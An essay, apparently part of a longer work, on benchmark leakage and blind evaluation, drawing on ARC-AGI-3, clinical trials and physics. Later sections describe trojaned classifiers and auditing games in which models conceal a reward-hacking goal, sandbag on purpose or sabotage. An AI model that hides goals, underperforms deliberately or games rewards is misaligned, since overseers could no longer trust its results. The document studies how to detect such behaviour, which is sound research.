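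In July 2026, OpenAI argued that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness limited its model's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI switched on one setting that retains the reasoning and another that summarises old material instead of deleting it, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

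By September, ARC Prize was testing models with two harnesses. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reports results on 55 private games with both. In the *Standard* harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter* preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. The table shows four of the six reasoning-effort levels that ARC Prize tested.

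| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted pair, 62.7% and 99.9%, takes the best result from each column. Choosing the best of six raises the Standard harness's figure more, because its scores vary so much. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter's worst score is still 34 points above the Standard harness's best. The article also acknowledges that the outlet's earlier coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a Standard harness score. The fair comparison on that harness is 62.7% with 7.8%.

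The gap between the harnesses probably arises because an agent learns an unfamiliar game much better when it can remember its earlier thinking, and it shouldn't be treated as leakage. According to ARC Prize, the adapter contains no strategies for these games. OpenAI uses the same kind of memory in its products, so people who use the model for other work get the same help. OpenAI did choose its two settings after studying failures on this benchmark, but a choice of two on-off settings conveys at most two bits, far too little to describe the rules of 55 hidden games. Faisal reports a similar gap for a Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, at 97.5% and 49.8%, so the effect isn't limited to OpenAI.

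However, the comparison can't show whether the model's developers trained it on similar games. The same model appears in both columns, so such training would raise both scores, and the gap between them wouldn't reveal it. Outsiders also can't read the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves, which makes it harder to tell what the model already knew from what it worked out during play.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game, the model wrote a route finder, then added programs for fighting guards and predicting patrols. These programs would have been designer knowledge if a person had put them into the harness, but the model wrote them after encountering the game. The score could be the same either way, so a report should specify who wrote each part of the harness and when.

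People can still prepare successfully for hidden games. In the ARC-AGI-3 competition, Tufa Labs led at the end of June with a small model. According to ARC Prize, the model plays by writing Python, much as in the Duke harness. Faisal reports that the same team won in December with 72.56%. The entrants knew the type of game and legitimately designed for it, so their score reflects the team's preparation as well as the model's ability.

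In a strawberry benchmark, a harness that keeps a record of every room could help a learner notice that both of User2's slips happened near banana peel. That help is fair because real systems can have memory too. But leaving button presses out of the record has the same effect as deleting the button from the feature list.

### When one author builds both sets

Hiding the test environments doesn't help if designers can predict them from the habits of the people who made them. Suppose one person furnishes all the strawberry rooms and, without noticing, always puts the intended object nearest the window. A learner that picks whatever is nearest the window will pass in the tuning rooms and in every held-out room by the same person, so adding a hundred more of that person's rooms wouldn't expose the problem. If someone else furnishes a room with five objects placed at random, the learner will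 succeed one time in five.

An in-house studio makes all the ARC-AGI-3 games, public and private, under shared rules. The games rely only on basic ideas such as lasting objects, simple geometry, gravity and things that act with a purpose. Each starts with an easy level that teaches the player how the game works. Building these rules into a system may be reasonable, since they are public and people bring the same ideas to the games, but the rules also narrow what a private game can be.

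The studio has two defences against narrower regularities. It designed the private games to have little overlap with the public ones in how they work. It also checks whether one program can solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If each game needs 200 lines of code, a single program of 200 lines or fewer that solves both is a sign that the games are too alike. Builders of strawberry rooms could use the same check. A set of rooms that can all be solved by the rule "go to the object nearest the window" would fail it.

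The check works only for regularities that someone has turned into a program. Using rooms designed by several independent authors would give better protection, especially if the evaluator reported how well a method tuned on one author's rooms does in another's.

### How repeated scores reveal a hidden test

A hidden test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. An evaluator might have 100 fixed rooms, each with either the fruit or the button as its goal, and return the number of passes after every submission. A builder first submits a learner that always chooses the fruit. The next submission switches to the button in the first room only, and the total goes up or down by one, which reveals that room's goal. By repeating this for other rooms, the builder can work out all 100 goals in 100 submissions without learning anything about how to identify them. This requires a learner that can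 tell the rooms apart, which is easy if they always come in the same order.

Entrants rarely do anything so crude, but many small adjustments can have a similar effect. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that four years of ARC competitions allowed about 10,000 evaluations, and that ARC's makers took this as a sign that people had overfitted the benchmark. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions across two ARC competitions in 2026.

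Limiting what each score reveals, as the Ladder and the reusable holdout do, slows this down. A simpler option for toy benchmarks is to have the simulator generate new rooms and draw new goals for every submission, so that builders can't accumulate answers to particular rooms. They can still learn about the generator from their scores, so a secret test becomes closer to an open one if a team submits often enough.

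The largest models run on their makers' computers, so testing them means sending the tasks to the company. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) calls one set of puzzles "semi-private" for this reason and acknowledges the risk of leakage. ARC-AGI-3 divides its 110 private games equally into a semi-private set for such models and a fully private set for the competition, so the most capable models are not tested on the best-protected games. Astra's scores come from the semi-private set.

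### Published tasks in a model's training data

When a language model is trained on much of the internet, its training data may include the benchmark, its source code and discussions of the right answer, even if the model's developers never looked at any of them. Whiteson and colleagues didn't have to consider this problem.

*ARC-AGI-3* offers some direct evidence. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on older ARC puzzles, the prompt gave the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. The model still called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, as ARC does. Matching ten colours to ten digits at random would get both right about once in 90 attempts, so the model had almost certainly seen ARC material in training. This doesn't show whether it had seen the private puzzles, or how many points its familiarity added.

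Familiarity with a type of puzzle can help a model even if the private tasks never leak. Developers can have a model invent and solve new puzzles of the same type, then check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeated often enough, this produces millions of examples, and a private puzzle is likely to resemble one of them. The Foundation believes the leading models have been trained this way for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though it doesn't claim to know whether this was intentional. It therefore now wants private tasks to differ in kind from the public ones.

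A drop in scores on a newer test is weaker evidence. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that performance fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3 across all types of system between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Contamination of the older puzzles could explain the fall, but so could the difficulty of the newer ones, since people need about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task and about 30 for an ARC-AGI-1 task. To isolate contamination, researchers would have to write new puzzles that take people as long as the old ones and compare a model's scores on the two sets.

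Toy value-learning benchmarks leak easily because they are small and their papers explain the intended behaviour in plain words. A language model that avoids the bucket in the tomato grid may have worked out that the bucket only changes what it sees, or it may have read *AI Safety Gridworlds*. ARC-AGI-3 gives its games four-character codes and withholds their descriptive names so that a name can't reveal the goal. Builders of a gridworld can likewise replace tomatoes and buckets with meaningless symbols, then check the model's reasoning for details that nobody supplied, as the Foundation did with the colours. Any mention of watering would show that the model has recognised the test.

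A model might also recognise the test without mentioning it. Builders can check for this by making the bucket cell really water every plant when stepped on, and giving the model evidence of this. A model that responds to the evidence will use the bucket, while one that has only learned the published answer will avoid it.

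## Blind evaluation

Designers who have never seen a held-out room may still know that the strawberry is the right answer there. In a blind evaluation, the people who build or apply the method don't know the intended answer until the test is over. Doctors and physicists have long used similar blinding, and in a few AI experiments people now search a model for something others have planted in it, without knowing what it is.

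### Builders, operators and scorers

*Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* explains that blinding in clinical trials means concealing who got which treatment from the participants, the clinicians and the research team. A toy benchmark has three similar roles, which are building the method, running it in the test rooms and scoring the result.

The builder picks the learner's features and settings. If she doesn't know whether the fruit or the button is the goal in a given room, she can't leave the button out of the features because it is the wrong answer, or keep a setting because it produced a fruit-seeker. Blinding her therefore prevents leakage through features and tuning, at least where it depends on knowing which of the two concepts is right. It prevents leakage through the environment only if she also has no say in the design of the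 rooms. The people who design the rooms have to know the answer, so they should know nothing about the learner.

The operator may still have to decide things during the test, such as when to stop training, whether to repeat a run that crashed, or which of two heads to keep. If he knows the answer, he can tune the method at the last minute. Surgical trials have the same problem, since surgeons usually know which treatment they are giving. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* describes two solutions. In one trial, the surgeon inserted a catheter and then left a technician to deliver or withhold the radiofrequency energy. In others, the manufacturer supplied devices for inserting an implant into the palate, but left some of them empty. Similarly, an operator can start a sealed program in each room and return whatever it produces.

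The scorer has to know the intended concept, but not which method produced the behaviour. Blinding prevents the scorer from favouring a method after the test, whether by giving it the benefit of the doubt or by dropping its worst run. It does not change the builder's features, settings or rooms. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) blinds only the scoring. Four people and two AI models rated sets of images meant to show what parts of a vision model respond to, without being told which method had made each set.

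Hiding the answer only from the learner closes none of the three routes, because the designers can still use the answer on the learner's behalf. They did so for the learner without a button feature, the lucky learner picked from 20 settings, and the learner whose button stood behind three locked doors, though nobody told any of these learners what their teachers wanted.

### Two assessors, one patient

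Some clinical trials have one assessor who knows which treatment each patient received and another who doesn't. Both assess the same patients, so differences between trials can't explain a gap between their judgements. Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected such trials for three kinds of subjective outcome, and *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* summarises the results.

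| Subjective outcome | Unblinded result compared with blinded result | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no, such as "still ill" | odds ratio multiplied by 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Score on a scale | shifted by 0.23 standard deviations in the treatment's favour | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Time until an event | hazard ratio (relative rate of events) multiplied by 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.93 |

Suppose a treatment does nothing, and blinded assessors judge 50 out of 100 patients in each group to be still ill. If the lack of blinding multiplies the odds of this judgment by 0.64 in the treated group, unblinded assessors would find only 39 out of 100 treated patients still ill, and the treatment would appear to have a sizeable effect.

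*The impact of blinding on trial results* rates evidence from comparisons within trials as moderately certain and evidence from comparisons between blinded and unblinded trials as less certain. The bias also depends on how subjective the outcome is. In an analysis that pooled objective and subjective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01, a negligible effect. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* gives death from any cause as an outcome that an unblinded assessor is unlikely to distort.

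Checking by program whether a strawberry is on the pedestal leaves about as little room for judgement as recording whether a patient died. The clinical figures therefore give no reason to expect much scoring bias in a toy benchmark with an automatic performance function. They are more relevant when a person or a language model decides whether an answer is close enough, though an AI judge may not err by the same amount as a doctor.

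According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no analysis can reliably correct for this kind of bias once it has entered a trial. The same lesson applies to all three jobs. No one can subtract leakage from a strawberry score afterwards, because that would require knowing which features and settings the builders would have chosen without the leaked knowledge.

### Finishing the analysis before seeing the result

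Physics offers a closer parallel to tuning. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) recall in *Blind analysis* that Richard Feynman and other physicists noticed that new estimates of physical constants were often closer to the published values than their margins of error would lead one to expect. A physicist who stops looking for mistakes once a result seems right is doing the same thing as a builder who debugs her learner only until it fetches the fruit.

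The remedy is to hide the result from researchers while they work. Stanford News (2015) describes researchers working on altered data and not learning their actual results until the analysis is mostly complete. Christensen quotes a stricter definition from MacCoun and Perlmutter, which requires every analytical decision and all debugging to be finished first. For example, a computer might add a secret number to a measured constant and reveal that number only after the physicists have fixed their programs and decided which readings to discard.

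Blind evaluation takes at least two parties, one to blind the data and one to design the analysis, as Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* points out. Its advantage over publishing a fixed plan beforehand is that the analyst can still respond to surprises in the data.

An experiment in the same issue of *Nature* shows how much freedom an analyst has. Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015) gave 29 research teams the same data set and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link. The median estimate was that dark-skinned players were 1.3 times more likely to get a red card, but estimates ranged from slightly less likely to several times more likely. A single team could have tried all 29 analyses, reported its favourite, and defended almost any of these answers.

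A builder can work with a score that doesn't depend on the goal, even though she can't hide a result like "the learner fetched the fruit" by adding a secret number to it. The evaluator could count the practice rooms in which the learner either fetched the fruit or pressed the button, but not both, and tell her only the total. If the total is low, she knows that the program is broken. The total would be the same whichever concept was intended, so she can't use it to steer the learner towards the right one.

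MacCoun and Perlmutter say that researchers still have to test how well the various forms of blinding work. Toy benchmarks can therefore borrow a procedure from physics and a good reason for using it, but not an estimate of how much leakage it would remove. IRM's 55-point gain from the test labels on ColoredMNIST is a better guide to how much leakage can affect results.

### Spoons that turn into lawn mowers

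A *trojan* is a flaw that someone deliberately trains into a network so that a particular trigger produces a wrong answer. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) describes an image classifier with 12 of them. Some triggers are small patches stuck onto the image, others are changes of visual style, and the rest are ordinary objects in the scene. One patch, a strawberry, makes the network classify a red wolf as a goose.

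*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that used this classifier. The contest had two challenges, which blinded different people.

In one competition, entrants had to produce ten pictures or captions for each of the 12 published trojans. For each trojan, 100 people looked at these and tried to pick the trigger from a list of eight. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, and the best earlier method had reached 49%. An entry by Yun and colleagues beat that. However, only the people picking the triggers were blind, so an entrant who knew that a trigger was a fork could adjust the method until the pictures looked like forks. The new record therefore doesn't rule out leakage through tuning.

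The other challenge was to find four more triggers that the organisers had kept secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The spoon made the network classify the input as a lawn mower in about a quarter of attempts. Two of the five entries found all four triggers, two found three, and one found only the spoon. These results are far better evidence than the record, because entrants could not tune their methods towards answers they had not been given.

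It is less clear how much the entries' results depended on their methods, because the rules allowed "any means necessary", including human guesswork. *TextCAVs* (2024), which describes one of the two fully successful methods, presents its success as a sign of its potential for *interactive* debugging. The method measures how strongly the network responds to any concept the user types in, so a user with good hunches will do better. Its automatic version looks for concepts that affect the flawed network but not a clean one, and the owner of a real flawed system may have no clean one to compare it with.

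The organisers also accepted "wooden spoon" for the spoon and "flowerpot" for the potted plant. Both decisions seem fair, but a scorer should make such decisions without knowing who made the guess.

### Searching a model for a hidden goal

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to behave badly in a particular way, and another team has to find out how. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a language model trained to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blinded teams found the objective.

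Every team had a model with something to find, so this game couldn't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added harmless models. A "red" team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on a test of ability. A "blue" team of similar size had to say which ones. A referee enforced the rules and judged the blue team's evidence. Before the real game, they played an easy one to check the handover and look for gaps in the barriers between the teams.

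The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. The team then got permission to train the models and, still not knowing its first score, classified two correctly. Deciding by coin toss would get 2.5 right on average.

Afterwards, the teams investigated more techniques together, knowing the answers, and some looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that this isn't strong evidence that the blue team could have won with them. Developers of strawberry learners seldom distinguish such results from blind ones, although they run most of their tests knowing the answers.

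*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more successful audit. A human auditor, working with an automated agent, had two hours to sort five models into saboteurs and harmless ones, and classified all five correctly. Guessing independently for each model would achieve this once in 32 attempts on average. From the agent's summary and scores alone, the auditor would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. He caught the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself. These saboteurs made no attempt to hide, whereas Taylor and colleagues' red team was trying to beat its auditors, so the two results don't show that one group of auditors was better than the other.

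People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* uses AI agents as the auditors instead, since they can start each attempt without knowing the answer. In the game from Marks and colleagues, a single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%.

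Anthropic acknowledges that it used this game both to develop and to test the agents, and that the results may be unrepresentative despite its precautions. Restarting an agent erases its memory, but its designers still remember the game, so designer knowledge leakage was possible even though the agents were blind.

AuditBench partly fixes this. It has 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours, and Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their auditing tools on 12 models with six of those behaviours. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs, compared with 35.5% when it could only chat with the model. However, these averages seem to include the six behaviours used for tuning. A separate average for the other eight would be better evidence of how the tools perform on behaviours their designers hadn't worked on.

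### A blind strawberry test

Auditors look for a goal that somebody has already put into a model. In the strawberry test, the learner has to find the goal, so the test should blind the people who build and run the learner. It needs a world team, a learner team, an operator and a referee.

1. The teams write down the claim. It might be that, given 100 button labels and five inspections, the learner will pursue whatever the inspector has in mind.
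2. The world team builds some practice rooms and 20 sealed ones, knowing nothing about the learner. In ten sealed rooms the goal is a strawberry on the pedestal, in the other ten it is a pressed button, and the order is random. All five inspections in each room cover cases where the fruit and the button disagree. Some sealed rooms also contain new ways to press the button, as Yudkowsky's specification suggests.
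3. The learner team builds and tunes its program on the practice rooms. It keeps a written list of every design choice, including each feature added or left out and each setting tried. Beside each choice it writes the reason, and whether the builders of a real system could have made the same choice.
4. The learner team hands over the frozen code, the settings, the random seeds, and rules for when to stop training and what to do after a crash. The referee records a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anybody alters them.
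5. The operator runs the program once in each sealed room and wipes its memory in between. Nobody sees a score until all 20 runs are over.
6. A program scores the runs, counting a room as failed if the learner does both things or neither. The referee publishes all 20 results together with the list of design choices.

| Learner | Fruit rooms (of 10) | Button rooms (of 10) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
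| Always fetches the fruit | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Always presses the button | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Guesses independently in each room | 5 on average | 5 on average | 10 on average |
| Fetches the fruit unless the inspections are unusually persuasive | 10 | perhaps 5 | perhaps 15 |
| Follows the inspections | up to 10 | up to 10 | up to 20 |

A learner with a fixed preference scores exactly 10, however its designers built that preference in. A learner that guesses has about a 2% chance of reaching 15, the same as in the coin-toss control, so 15 is a reasonable pass mark. The referee should still report scores for the two kinds of room separately, because a learner with a strong preference for fruit could reach 15 while getting half the button rooms wrong.

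A moderately good learner, one that succeeds in 70% of rooms, will miss the pass mark more often than not. One that succeeds in 80% will reach it about four times in five, and one that succeeds in 90% almost certainly will. With 40 rooms and a pass mark of 27, the guesser would still pass about 2% of the time, but the 70% learner would pass about 70% of the time.

Withholding scores until the end matters because there are equal numbers of fruit rooms and button rooms. Someone who learned after each room whether their guess was right could count how many rooms of each kind remained and always guess the more common kind. This would raise the average score from 10 to about 12.3 without using the inspections.

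The 2% also applies only to a single entry. If ten teams enter learners that only guess, the chance that at least one passes is 19%. The referee therefore has to report how many teams entered, including those that withdrew.

The operator can check the blinding by running the same program in 20 more rooms with no inspections, as an uninformative control. A score of 15 in these rooms would suggest that the answer had reached the learner some other way, perhaps through a file name such as "button_07".

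Even a perfect score of 20 would leave one route for leakage partly open. The learner team knows that every room is about a strawberry or a button, so it can supply a feature for each, and the learner needs only one reliable inspection to choose between them. Following its teachers in this way is a useful result, but the learner's designers supplied both concepts. The written list will show this, so readers can treat the result as evidence about choosing between two known concepts.

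### What blinding costs

The rooms take little compute to run, so the main demand is people's time. Taylor and colleagues allowed their blue team 40 person-hours for the practice game and 240 for the real one, not counting preparation or the red team's work. A small research group may not have enough people to form two teams that don't discuss their work with each other. It could arrange with another group for each to build the rooms for the other's learner.

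Researchers also have little to gain from blind evaluation. MacCoun and Perlmutter list two main obstacles to blind analysis. One is finding a way to hide the result without spoiling the data for analysis, and the other is motivation, since blinding can make it harder to get the result one wants. A group that blinds its own test may publish a score of 12 next to a rival's unblinded 19. Journals or funders could change this by asking for a blind result before they accept a claim that a method identifies concepts.

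Keeping the rooms secret is easier than keeping an environment distribution secret, because the rooms need to stay secret only until the test is over. After that, the learner team can use them for practice. A different world team should build the next set, since the learner team will have studied 20 examples of the first team's design preferences.

### Builders who guess the answer

Blinding fails if the builders can guess the information withheld from them. Four of the published trojans in Casper and colleagues' competition had ordinary objects as triggers: a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut. An entrant who guessed that the secret triggers were also food and tableware would have been right about half of them, a spoon and a carrot.

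Anyone who has read about the strawberry test will expect a physical object to compete with a label button. Balancing the rooms makes it useless to guess which of the two is the goal, but guessing the pair still helps. To support a claim that a method can find concepts its designers hadn't foreseen, the world team has to use other candidates. For example, the labels in one room might fit both "the heaviest object is on the mat" and "User1 has left the room", and another room might have three candidates.

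The referee can measure how easy the pairs were to guess by asking each member of the learner team, before the rooms are opened, to list the concepts they expect to find. If their lists cover 14 of the 20 rooms, only the other six provide much evidence about unforeseen concepts.

Language models are good at this sort of guessing. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that AI investigators can match an expected explanation through memorisation or informed guessing, so blinding the people around them isn't enough. In AuditBench, the agent submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them matches the hidden behaviour. The hidden behaviours include flattery, self-promotion and making up citations, which an agent that had never contacted the model might well propose. Running such an agent would show how much of the 35.5% comes from knowing how models usually misbehave.

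*Pando* (2026) instead scores auditing methods on their predictions. Its models follow a known decision tree, a fixed sequence of yes-or-no questions, and a method earns credit for predicting a model's behaviour on new cases better than an auditor who can only question the model. A lucky description of the rule earns little credit unless it also yields correct predictions. World teams could similarly use arbitrary rules as goals, such as "a round object is on the mat unless the lamp is lit". Builders would find these rules very hard to guess, but the rules are also less like anything a teacher would want. A learner would score worse in such rooms for preferring goals that people actually have, though that preference may be legitimate.
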